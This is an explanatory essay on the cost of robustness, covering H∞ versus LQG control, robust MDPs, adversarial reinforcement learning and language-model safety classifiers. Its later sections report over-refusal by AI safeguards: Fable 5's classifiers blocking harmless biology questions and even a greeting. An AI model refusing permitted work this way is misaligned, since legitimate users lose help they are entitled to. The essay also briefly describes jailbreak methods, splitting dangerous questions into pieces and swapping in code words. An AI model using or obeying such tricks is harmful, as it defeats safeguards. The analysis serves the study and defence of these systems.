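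H-infinity (H∞) control minimises the largest possible ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance, without assuming anything about the disturbance's shape. For a linear system, this maximum is the squared amplification at the frequency where the system responds most strongly.

Interest in worst-case methods grew partly because LQG controllers turned out to be fragile. Engineers already knew that a continuous-time LQR controller stays stable even if the actuators are only half as strong as its model assumes. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that adding a Kalman filter removes this guarantee. In Doyle's two-state example, if the designer puts enough weight on deviations and assumes enough random disturbance, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed actuator strength, in either direction, makes the system unstable. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement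 learning* (2018) gives a discrete-time version in which the optimal controller works only while the true strength is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the assumed one, so actuators that are a tenth of a percent too strong destabilise the system.

The problem still comes up in practice at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory that uses feedback controllers to keep its mirrors aligned. Noise from these controllers hides faint signals at low frequencies. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) computed the LQG controllers that minimise this noise for one of the alignment loops. All of them had phase margins (the extra lag a loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable) below 10 degrees, while engineers usually want at least 30. Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies generally amplifies them at others, a tradeoff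 quantified by Bode's integral. Here the amplification reached about 70 times its low-frequency value. MacMillan and McCuller therefore minimise the noise subject to an H∞ limit on that peak. The resulting controllers are somewhat noisier in ideal conditions but have acceptable margins when the instrument drifts.

Fragility also limits how well an ordinary controller can perform when its model is learned from data. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) proved a lower bound on the extra cost of any controller learned from N recorded runs. The bound is proportional to H/(F·N), where F measures how much a run reveals about the unknown parameter and H measures how steeply the cost rises if the designer gets that parameter slightly wrong. In an example based on Doyle's, the measurement noise and the weight on control effort both equal σ, and H grows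 as σ^(−3/2) as σ shrinks. Making σ a hundred times smaller raises the number of runs needed for a given extra cost about a thousandfold. With too few runs, a fixed robust controller may perform better than the ordinary controller an engineer could actually build from the estimated model, even with no attacker.

### A worked example

Doyle's example depends on noisy measurements. To see the cost of caution alone, take a boat in a narrow channel whose controller knows exactly where it is. Let x be its distance from the centre line, positive to the right and negative to the left. At each step the helm adds a correction u, the waves add random noise w with variance 1, and a wind may add a disturbance δ:

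x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t) + δ(t)

Each step costs x² + u², and the controller steers back by a fixed fraction K of the distance, so u = −Kx.

With no wind, the boat's position has variance 1/(K(2 − K)), and the average cost per step is (1 + K²)/(K(2 − K)). For K up to 1, the worst wind is steady. A steady wind of strength d pushes the boat outwards until the correction balances it at x = d/K. The cost per step is then d²(1 + 1/K²), so the worst-case squared amplification is 1 + 1/K².

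| K | Average x² | Average u² | Average cost, no wind | Increase over the best | Worst-case squared amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 | 1.171 | 0.447 | 1.618 | – | 3.62 |
| 0.758 | 1.062 | 0.611 | 1.673 | 3.4% | 2.74 |
| 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 23.6% | 2.00 |
| 1.200 | 1.042 | 1.500 | 2.542 | 57.1% | 3.81 |

The best ordinary controller has K = 0.618, and the best worst-case controller has K = 1. Waves are as likely to push the boat back towards the centre as further out, so correcting only 62% of each deviation saves effort. A steady wind never pushes the boat back, so a controller designed for one corrects the whole deviation at once. When there is no wind, its penalty for control effort is more than twice the ordinary controller's, and it keeps the boat only slightly closer to the centre.

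The first part of this protection is cheap. Raising K from 0.618 to 0.758 cuts the worst-case amplification by 24% and adds 3.4% to the ordinary cost. Going all the way to K = 1 brings the reduction to 45% but adds 23.6%. Per unit of amplification removed, the step from 0.758 to 1 costs about seven times as much as the step from 0.618 to 0.758. The price grows with the square of the distance from the best ordinary controller:

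price = 2.618 × (K − 0.618)² / (K(2 − K))

A small departure from the ordinary optimum barely worsens average performance, which is nearly flat there. Worst-case performance improves immediately because it is not at its own optimum at that point.

Among controllers of this form, those with K between 0.618 and 1 make up the trade-off frontier, where training cannot remove the trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. A controller with K = 1.2 steers past the centre line at every step and performs worse than any of them on an ordinary day. This extra loss is excess conservatism, because the controller is also less robust. It does worse against its own worst disturbance, a wind that reverses at each step, than the ordinary controller does against a steady wind.

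Even the H∞ controller, with K = 1, is robust only to the kind of disturbance in the formula. If the rudder is m times as strong as the controller was designed for, the boat stays stable as long as m is below 2/K. The ordinary controller tolerates a rudder up to 3.2 times as strong as expected, while the H∞ controller tolerates only up to twice the expected strength because it steers harder.

### What makes caution expensive

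Few real systems face either pure noise or a pure adversary. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, borrowed the idea of adversarial training to combine the two. Their controller minimises

limit as T → ∞ of (1/T) · E [ max over δ of the total cost over T steps ], with the sum of |δ(t)|² at most T·ε

The expectation is taken over the random noise. The adversary sees the noise only up to the current step and may add disturbances whose average squared size is at most ε. This reduces to the ordinary problem when ε = 0 and to the H∞ problem when there is no random noise.

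To solve it, Lee and colleagues replace the budget with a charge of γ² for each unit of squared disturbance. A large γ makes attacks expensive for the adversary, so the controller can nearly ignore them, and lowering γ makes it more cautious. The boat shows how this works. Let P be the future cost that the controller expects from each unit of squared deviation. The adversary can make any deviation worse, which inflates that figure to M:

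M = γ²P / (γ² − P),  K = M / (1 + M),  P = 1 + K

When γ is infinite, M and P are both 1.618, and K is 0.618. At γ = 4, the ordinary cost is only 0.16% higher. At γ = 2, M rises to 3.14, so the controller weights a deviation at nearly twice its ordinary cost and corrects a fraction K = 0.758 of it. As γ approaches √2, M grows without limit and K approaches 1.

For systems that the controller observes fully, Lee and colleagues proved an upper and a lower bound on the price. In simplified form:

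C₁ · σ²η² / γ⁴ ≤ price ≤ C₂ · σ² / (γ⁴ν)

Here σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise, and C₁ and C₂ depend on other properties of the system. When γ is large, doubling it divides both bounds by about 16. The bounds include σ² because a cautious controller loses performance by overreacting to ordinary noise, and without that noise it would not incur this loss.

The other two quantities measure how easily the controller and disturbances can move the system. ν measures the controller's influence in the direction where it is weakest. If ν is small, the system has poor controllability, and the upper bound on the performance lost to robustness is high. η measures how far disturbances can move the system under the ordinary controller, in the direction where they move it most. A large η necessarily increases the loss, because an adversary could do much damage and the robust controller has to behave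 quite differently from the ordinary one to prevent it.

A high upper bound allows a large loss of performance but doesn't prove that one occurs, so an experiment was needed to test whether poor controllability causes it. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, simulated a system with a position and a velocity. The controller can change only the velocity, and at each step the position moves by ρ times the velocity. When ρ is small, correcting even a small error in position takes a large change in velocity, and a controller that guards against pushes on the position makes such changes in response to ordinary noise too. As ρ rose from 0.3 to 1.2, the gap between the ordinary and the robust controller shrank steadily. In the later paper's simulations of controllers that cannot see the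 full state, poor controllability and poor observability together made the trade-off even worse.

The bounds apply only when γ is far enough above the smallest value for which a stable controller exists. They give little information about a controller close to the pure H∞ extreme, where most of the boat's performance loss occurs.

A moderate amount of caution can also help when the disturbance is neither purely random nor designed to be the worst case. Lee and colleagues simulated the pitch control of a Boeing 747 with four controllers. With purely random noise, the ordinary controller did best and their mixed controller came close. When the average of the noise drifted slowly up and down, as a changing wind might, the mixed controller beat the ordinary one, the H∞ one and an older compromise between those two. The ordinary controller's design assumed no such drift.

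### Uncertain transition rules

Reinforcement learning usually deals with nonlinear systems. A Markov decision process (MDP) represents such a task by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. In a robust MDP, the adversary may pick these probabilities from an uncertainty set, and the designer looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed return (the maximin objective). If the set contains only the estimated probabilities, the solution is the ordinary policy, and robustness causes no loss in return. As the set grows, the loss may stay at zero at first and then jump.

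Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, introduces a small task that can show what is lost by guarding against an error that does not occur. An agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability p and otherwise to a bad state. The second leads to the good state with probability 1 − p. The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives none. Suppose the designer estimates p at 0.8 but allows for an error of up to ε. If ε is below 0.3, the first action is better for every p in that range, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one and succeeds 80% of the time if the estimate is right. If ε is above 0.3, p could be less than one half, and the policy with the best guarantee is to toss a coin, which succeeds half the time whatever p is. At ε = 0.35, the coin toss raises the guaranteed success rate from 45% to 50%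 but lowers the rate expected under the designer's estimate from 80% to 50%.

The agent can avoid much of that loss if p stays the same and it has a memory. It can toss a coin the first time, then repeat its first action if that succeeded and switch if it failed. Its second choice succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half and is 68% at p = 0.8. The maximin objective does not favor this policy, because it counts only the worst p, and at p = 0.5 every policy does equally well.

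The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Most algorithms assume a rectangular set, in which the adversary picks the worst transition probabilities independently for each state (s-rectangular) or for each pair of state and action ((s,a)-rectangular). This makes planning tractable, because an algorithm can work backwards through the task and solve a small worst-case problem at each state. For general sets, even computing the worst case of one given policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all large problems.

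Rectangular sets are pessimistic because they allow combinations of disturbances that cannot occur. Suppose a van can take a road over two mountain passes, which takes 20 minutes in good weather, or a motorway that always takes 40. Snow adds 15 minutes at a pass, but a storm can reach only one pass at a time. The mountain road therefore takes at most 35 minutes, and a robust planner should choose it. A planner with a rectangular set adds both delays, gets a worst case of 50 minutes and sends the van along the motorway. The van then arrives 20 minutes later than necessary on an ordinary day and 5 minutes later in a storm. All of this loss is excess conservatism, and it arises because the designer's model allows snow at both passes at once.

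Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, linked the states through a small number of underlying factors, each with its own uncertainty set, that determine all the transition probabilities. If one factor is how fast a machine wears out, an adversary that makes wear faster in one state also makes it faster in the other states that depend on that factor. An efficient algorithm still finds the best robust policy. In two numerical examples, this policy had a higher return than the s-rectangular one both under the estimated probabilities and in the worst case.

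### Deciding how much to guard against

A maximin policy can give up a great deal of ordinary return for a tiny improvement in the worst case, as the coin toss does. One remedy is to change the objective. The regret of a policy under given transition probabilities is the return of the best policy for those probabilities minus the policy's own return. Minimising the largest regret takes account of good conditions as well as bad ones, because a policy that wastes an easy opportunity also has high regret. For the two-action task at ε = 0.35, p lies between 0.45 and 1, and the policies without memory compare as follows:

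| Policy | Success at p = 0.8 | Guaranteed success | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 80% | 45% | 10 points |
| Coin toss (best guarantee) | 50% | 50% | 50 points |
| First action 91% of the time (least regret) | 75% | 46% | 9 points |

The minimum-regret policy gives up 4 points of guaranteed success compared with the coin toss and gains 25 points in the expected case.

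In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) define regret differently, as the difference between a policy's return without an attacker and its return with one. By this definition, a policy that earns nothing in either case has no regret. Relative degradation has the same flaw. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can lower natural performance. For one method, they add a final step in which the agent chooses, at each observation, between the action with the highest expected return and the action with the lowest regret. This allows the agent to be cautious only where a false reading would do serious harm.

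They also tested their methods on simulated robots with random errors in the sensor readings. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, their method RAD-PPO earned 4,426 points undisturbed and 4,387 with the errors. WocaR-PPO, which trains for a high worst-case return, earned 3,993 and 4,128. RAD-PPO also scored higher than WocaR-PPO in both conditions on Hopper, a one-legged robot. These results suggest that some of the maximin policy's loss was avoidable, though random errors are a weak attack, and some of the gap may come from training that settled on a poor policy. RAD-PPO's undisturbed score on HalfCheetah is also well below what the robot can achieve. A third method, PA-ATLA-PPO, which trained against a learned attacker, earned 6,289 there undisturbed, but only 3,414 with the random errors.

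Another remedy keeps the worst-case objective and chooses the size of the uncertainty set with more care. Designers often make the set large enough to contain the true model with, say, 95% probability. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, object that this figure has no particular connection with how well the resulting decision performs. They propose to measure robustness directly, by how fast a decision's expected cost rises as the set grows from nothing. They call this rate worst-case sensitivity, and for small sets it gives

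worst-case cost ≈ expected cost + g(ε) × worst-case sensitivity

where g(ε) is √ε or ε, depending on the type of set. For one common type, the sensitivity equals the standard deviation of the cost. For another, it is the gap between the highest and lowest possible cost. Planning for the worst case over a small set therefore amounts to ordinary planning with a penalty on how widely the costs spread.

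A designer can then solve the problem for several set sizes, plot expected cost against sensitivity, and stop where further protection starts to raise expected cost steeply. For the boat, this would mean choosing a K near 0.758 rather than 1. In the two-action task, the trade-off is linear. A policy that takes the first action with probability q has a sensitivity of 2q − 1, and each reduction of 0.1 in sensitivity lowers expected success by 3 points. Reducing sensitivity is therefore worthwhile only if the estimate of p could be wrong by more than 0.3, the point at which the robust policy changed.

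If the curve shows a large loss in performance at every size, Gotoh and colleagues recommend changing the system itself. In their inventory example, a contract that lets a shop return unsold stock makes the shop's costs less sensitive to errors in the demand forecast, so the shop can order less cautiously. Their theory covers single decisions, but not yet the long sequences of decisions that a controller makes.

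### Classifiers and language models

Guarding against an attack that never comes need not make an image classifier perform worse. A ship's steering controller must set its correction before it is known whether the wind will blow, and the best correction for a calm day differs from the best one for a windy day. But the best label for a photograph of a cat is "cat" whether or not an attacker alters the pixels, and giving that label takes no extra effort that could be saved when there is no attack.

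Suppose a single number describes each picture, −1 for every cat and +1 for every dog. If an attacker can shift the number by up to 0.3, a classifier with its boundary at 0 still labels every picture correctly. A classifier with its boundary at 0.8 labels every unaltered picture correctly, but the attacker can make it mistake dogs for cats. Moving the boundary to 0 makes it fully robust without lowering its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The same is possible in any number of dimensions if the gap between the classes is more than twice the largest change the attacker can make. If adversarial training lowers a classifier's accuracy on such data, the loss must have another cause, such as too little data or too small a network.

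A language model that answers questions is in a similar position. If a request were known to be harmless, refusing it would protect nobody, and the robust answer would be the ordinary one. The model hedges when the user's purpose is unclear, because two people with different aims may send the same words. This uncertainty comes from missing information and would remain even if caution took no effort.

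Like robust controllers, agents built on language models lose some performance by guarding against disturbances that do not occur. An agent that copies a database before each change, or runs a full set of tests before it installs an update, spends time on every task to guard against failures that happen on few of them. Even an agent that knows exactly what its user wants has to decide how many of these precautions to take. Under a fixed time limit, taking them means it will finish fewer tasks when nothing goes wrong.

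## When an attacker can make different situations look the same

If two situations call for different responses and an attacker can make them produce the same observation, the system will get at least one of them wrong. No training method can prevent this, because the observation doesn't show which response is right.

Imagine a delivery robot that is equally likely to reach junction L, where it must turn left, or junction R, where it must turn right. An attacker who controls its camera can show either junction in place of the other. If the robot always trusts the camera, it succeeds on every ordinary run and fails on every run under attack. If it follows the camera with probability m (at least one half) and otherwise turns the other way, it succeeds with probability m on an ordinary run and 1 − m under attack. No other way of using the camera picture gives two success rates that add up to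 more than 100%. Each percentage point of success gained under attack therefore means losing one on ordinary runs, until the robot is choosing its turns at random.

Real attackers seldom have that much control. The size of the loss depends on how often changes within the perturbation set can make situations that need different responses look the same. This frequency varies greatly between pictures, sensor readings and written requests.

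### The distance between image classes

In the earlier example with every cat at −1 and every dog at +1, the classes are 2 apart. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the best possible results depend on ε:

| Largest change ε | Best worst-case accuracy | Best natural accuracy at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Above 2 | 50% | 50% |

At ε = 1.5, an attacker can move a cat and a dog to the same point between them, so no classifier withstands attacks on both. A boundary at 0.9 protects every cat and still labels unaltered dogs correctly, so natural accuracy doesn't fall. Above ε = 2, the attacker can make a cat look the same as an unaltered dog, so a classifier that protects every cat must label unaltered dogs as cats.

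Some research uses perturbation sets large enough to cross the true boundary between classes. For handwritten digits, researchers have used values of ε as large as 0.4 on a scale from black (0) to white (1). A change of that size can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, so a new stroke can look almost as bright as an old one. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered digits within such limits until people read them as different digits. Robust classifiers, including some with certificates, still gave the altered digits their original labels.

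The usual training objective makes this mistake worse, because it pairs each altered picture with the label of the original. If the alteration has turned a 3 into a 5, the classifier learns to label the 5 as a 3. The standard test counts that answer as correct, so when ε is large enough to allow such changes, a worse classifier can get a higher score for worst-case accuracy.

The limits in common use for colour photographs are much smaller. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between the closest pictures from different classes in four standard datasets, after removing a few duplicates with conflicting labels. In CIFAR-10's training set, even the closest pair has a pixel value that differs by about 54 steps out of 255. An attacker limited to 8 steps can narrow that gap by at most 16 steps, by altering both pictures. The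 smallest gap in the four datasets, about 24 steps in a collection of house numbers, is still more than 16.

With gaps this wide, a classifier can be both fully accurate and fully robust on these pictures, as in the cat-and-dog example. Yang and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Overlap between classes therefore cannot explain why robust CIFAR-10 models score 12 points lower on average than the best ordinary model.

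The measurement covers only the pictures in the datasets, and a larger collection would contain closer pairs. For ImageNet, Yang and colleagues used a version that merges similar classes into a few broad groups, which leaves out the hardest distinctions, such as those between related breeds of dog. The classifier in their proof also has access to the examples it must label, whereas a trained network has to generalise to new ones.

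### False observations of a state

Zhang and colleagues define a state-adversarial Markov decision process as a control task in which an attacker picks each observation from B(s), the set of allowed false states. An ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state, but they proved that such a policy may not exist under observation attacks.

For example, a robot that always turns left has a guaranteed success rate of 100% at junction L and 0% at junction R, and one that always turns right has the reverse. No policy guarantees 100% at both, so the designer has to decide how much each starting point matters. Zhang and colleagues trained their agents to balance steady actions against ordinary return.

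Such conflicts may be rare, however. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, start from Q*(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state as the false observations that leave the best action unchanged:

B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : the action with the highest Q* is the same in s′ as in s }

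The consistency assumption is that B*(s) = B(s) for every state s, so the attacker can never show the agent a state that calls for a different action than the true state does.

If the assumption holds, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy. The best action in any false state the attacker can show is also the best action in the true state, so the agent acts as it would without an attacker and loses no return. No other policy can do better under attack, because the attacker can always show the true state, and no policy has a higher ordinary return than the optimal one. Li and colleagues give a longer proof using an equation for the values of actions under attack, but it depends on the same assumption.

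Taken literally, the assumption excludes most control tasks. It requires the best action to be the same in any two states less than ε apart. If the states form a continuous range, a chain of steps that small connects any state to any other, so one action would have to be best everywhere. For a car that must steer left in some states and right in others, the assumption fails somewhere between them.

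Li and colleagues allow for such exceptions and prove where they occur. Apart from places where Q* is discontinuous, every exceptional state is within ε of a state where two actions are equally good. They estimate that these exceptional states make up about ε^d of the state space, where d is the number of dimensions.

That estimate applies to ties at isolated points, but ties usually form a surface, because Q*(s, left) = Q*(s, right) is one equation in d unknowns. If a flat surface cuts a cube of side 1 in half, the states within ε of it make up a fraction 2ε of the cube, whatever d is. With ε = 0.01 and d = 10, that is 2% of the states rather than 10⁻²⁰. Even in Li and colleagues' one-dimensional example, a band about 2ε wide remains vulnerable to attack after nearly perfect training.

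The attacks matter less if the two actions have similar consequences. Suppose that moving the state by ε changes Q* by at most Lε for each action. A false observation can then trick the optimal policy into an action that is worse by at most 2Lε, and the total loss over a run is at most

2Lε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Where L is small, as on open ground, the ordinary policy is already nearly robust. Beside a cliff, L is very large, because a few centimetres separate a safe step from a fatal one.

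Small losses can also add up. Suppose a robot heads straight for a pillar, and the optimal policy without an attacker is to pass on the nearer side. Each time the robot drifts slightly left, the attacker makes it appear slightly right of centre, so it steers back to the right. Each correction does almost no harm by itself, but the robot eventually hits the pillar. A robust policy that always passes on the left avoids this, and with no attacker it loses only a little time on runs that begin to the right of centre.

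The assumption is more plausible for video games, on which Li and colleagues tested it with strong attacks. When a ball moves on the screen, some pixels change from background to ball, a far larger change than the attacker is allowed to make. The game's states are therefore well separated, like the classes in CIFAR-10. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to simulated robots. Its theory still assumes a finite list of actions, but a robot's motors accept a continuous range of commands. The best command usually varies slightly from one state to the next, so for robots the assumption can hold only approximately.

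Trained agents often fail under attack even in tasks where a robust optimum exists, because training leaves errors in the estimates of Q*.

### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Some observation attacks remove so much information that no policy can complete the task, as on the narrow bridge that Schott and colleagues describe. An agent that trains against such an attack gets no useful feedback, and it may learn to avoid its goal altogether. Schott and colleagues therefore limit the training attack separately in each situation. An attack qualifies as reward-preserving if

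Q(attack) ≥ Q(worst) + α · [Q(no attack) − Q(worst)]

Each Q is the return that the best policy for those conditions can earn, and α sets the method's trade-off. If the best policy could earn 100 points with no attack and 0 under the worst attack, α = 0.6 allows only attacks under which it could still earn at least 60. On the bridge, the best possible return drops sharply once the sensor error exceeds the bridge's width, so only weak attacks qualify. On open ground, it hardly drops until the error is large, so the agent can train against much stronger attacks.

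A deep-learning system cannot compute these best policies exactly, so Schott and colleagues substitute a slowly updated copy of the agent and train a neural network to predict the copy's return at each attack strength. At every step, the algorithm checks 40 strengths and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit but occasionally far above it.

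They fine-tuned an agent for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, against false sensor readings. Agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength and poorly at others. Training at random strengths gave broader protection. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 earned more than the agents trained at random strengths, both at every attack strength and with no attack. So at least some of the return that the other agents lost in the absence of an attack was avoidable. The evidence comes from one simulated robot, with three training runs per setting.

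Attackers in deployment don't have to respect α, so one who blinds the robot on a bridge it has to cross will still stop it. The method helps by keeping the agent from sacrificing ordinary return to prepare for attacks it can't withstand. But if a detour exists, weakening the attack on the bridge during training can hide a danger that the agent should avoid. Schott and colleagues show that when the strongest attacks destroy all reward everywhere, reward-preserving attacks leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The agent then learns to recover from disturbances but not to prefer safer routes.

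### Requests with more than one purpose

Even without tampering, a dual-use request can look the same to a language model whether it comes from a harmless user or a harmful one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives two prompts that ask for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The first reads like an engineering exercise, and the second asks more plainly how to light the charge. Either could have come from a fireworks technician or a bomb maker, but OpenAI's o3 model answered the first in full and refused the second.

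A simple model shows how overlap between harmless and harmful requests leads to over-refusal. Suppose a safety classifier scores each request. Scores for harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for harmful ones follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 3. If the system blocks every request that scores above 1, it catches 97.7% of harmful requests and blocks 15.9% of harmless ones. If a better classifier raises the harmful mean to 4, a threshold of 2 catches the same 97.7% and blocks only 2.3% of harmless requests.

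If attackers disguise their harmful requests by rewording them so that the mean score falls from 3 to 2, the threshold of 1 catches only 84.1% of them. To catch 97.7% again, the developer must lower the threshold to 0, which blocks half of all harmless requests.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, d the distance between the means, and R the damage from a miss divided by the damage from a false block. The expected damage is lowest at the threshold

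t = d/2 + (1/d) · ln[ (1 − p) / (pR) ]

With one harmful request in 1,000, this gives:

| Damage from a miss, in false blocks (R) | Harmless blocked, d = 3 | Harmful missed, d = 3 | Harmless blocked, d = 4 | Harmful missed, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 4,500 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 51.4% | 0.12% | 19.8% | 0.08% |
| 1,000,000 | 78.9% | 0.007% | 39.2% | 0.010% |

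If a miss is a million times as bad as a false block, the developer should block most harmless requests, even though only about one blocked request in 800 is harmful. For a given classifier, this is a point on the trade-off frontier rather than excess caution. Improving the classifier moves the frontier, until harmful and harmless requests overlap only where their wording doesn't reveal their purpose.

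### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic chose a very cautious threshold for Claude Fable 5. At launch in June 2026, its classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic and that harmless and harmful biology work often look alike. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

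Anthropic's tests before the launch gave it reason for concern. In one, teams with access to the model had 16 hours to plan a defence of rice crops against an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams of general biologists produced better plans than any of the three teams that included plant-disease specialists. The same help could let a weapons programme do without scarce experts.

The classifiers also blocked many requests that were almost certainly harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a safety margin and says it knew legitimate users would find the blocks frustrating. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release to everyone outside the company by weeks or months. Biology users lost a great deal compared with having an unrestricted Fable 5, but little compared with a delayed release, since the fallback, Claude Opus 4.8, was the best model that most of them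 could have used during the delay.

Users had good reason to complain. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after the launch, though the same question soon got a normal answer. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a bug report about a session that was blocked when the user had typed only "hello!" That block was an error, because a greeting has no hidden second purpose. The article also quotes an immunologist who complained that the word "cancer" set off the safeguards.

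An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The safeguards blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, 9 of 15 in college chemistry and 8 of 15 in college medicine. They blocked none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but the overall pattern fits Anthropic's account. A biology student could therefore have had nearly every question blocked even though Anthropic's average was fewer than 5% of sessions with a fallback.

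The damage also depended on what happened after a block. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each block counted as a failure. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 94.1%. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by about 1 point with the fallback to Opus 4.8 and by nearly 39 points without it, although this comparison mixes two testers' methods.

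Exam scores understate the loss from switching to Opus because an older model can answer most exam questions. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40.0% on a set of biology data-analysis problems that human experts had failed to solve. Researchers with such problems lose the most from the switch.

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the block. It rewrote the classifier's rules to allow specific harmless uses, asked outside and internal experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 now handles most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5.

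An 85% cut in blocked harmless requests can come from a better classifier, a looser threshold or both. In the model with bell curves, suppose the system starts with the cautious threshold, which blocks 78.9% of harmless requests. Loosening the threshold enough to block 85% fewer would raise the share of harmful requests missed from 0.007% to about 3.5%, nearly 500 times as many. To achieve the same cut without missing more harmful requests, a better classifier would have to move the means from 3 apart to about 5 apart. Anthropic says the new classifier draws finer distinctions and still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. Without catch rates from before and after the change, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from loosening an overly cautious threshold.

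The restriction on professional work lasted beyond August. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, advises against using either model for professional biology research or drug development. It also explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and files, so text that the user didn't write can trigger a block.

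A classifier needs information beyond the text, such as who sent it, to distinguish two identically worded requests. Anthropic now offers a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards for biology. The people it admits are no longer refused legitimate help because their requests look the same as an attacker's, a problem that better analysis of the text could not fix.

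### Filters for a narrower target

False refusals can be rare when the forbidden material is narrow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system meant mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. A language model generated training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples, one to screen requests and one to screen answers as the model produced them. On a test set of jailbreak attempts, the system cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

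Anthropic's successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused 0.05% of harmless production traffic and increased compute by about 1%. Most of the compute saving came from screening exchanges with a light first check based on the model's internal activity, and running a more compute-intensive classifier only on the suspicious ones.

The newer system also judges each answer together with the request that led to it. Attackers had learned to split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, or to have the model replace the names of chemicals with code words. An answer that uses code words can look harmless by itself, but the request that set up the code reveals what they mean. Anthropic showed the classifier both, so that it could distinguish two situations that had looked the same. This can improve safety without blocking a larger number of harmless users.

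These rates are shares of all traffic. If biology made up 1% of requests and accounted for every false refusal, a rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology requests were falsely refused. That is still far below the near-total block on Fable 5. Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it broadened them for Fable 5 because it was no longer certain that a narrow block was enough. Much of the rise in false refusals therefore came from the decision to block more questions.

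### Partial answers

A system that cannot tell two users apart can still look for a response that suits both reasonably well. Suppose 1% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, and a full answer to one of them does 200 times as much damage as it does good for a harmless user. Suppose also that a general overview gives harmless users 70% of the benefit and attackers 2% of the dangerous help. Counting a refusal as 0, the average values per request are:

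- full answer: 0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01
- overview: 0.70 × 0.99 − 0.02 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.65

A model that can only comply or refuse should refuse, which leaves harmless users with nothing. If it can also give the overview, those users lose only 30% of the benefit. Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model works similarly, because the weaker model's answer is often good enough for a student but less useful to a weapons programme.

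OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers, which Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one grader scores each response for safety (s) and another for helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

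r = h · s

The grader gives no credit for a dangerous answer, however helpful, and little for a bare refusal, because it hardly helps. It also gives credit for indirect help, such as explaining the risks or suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

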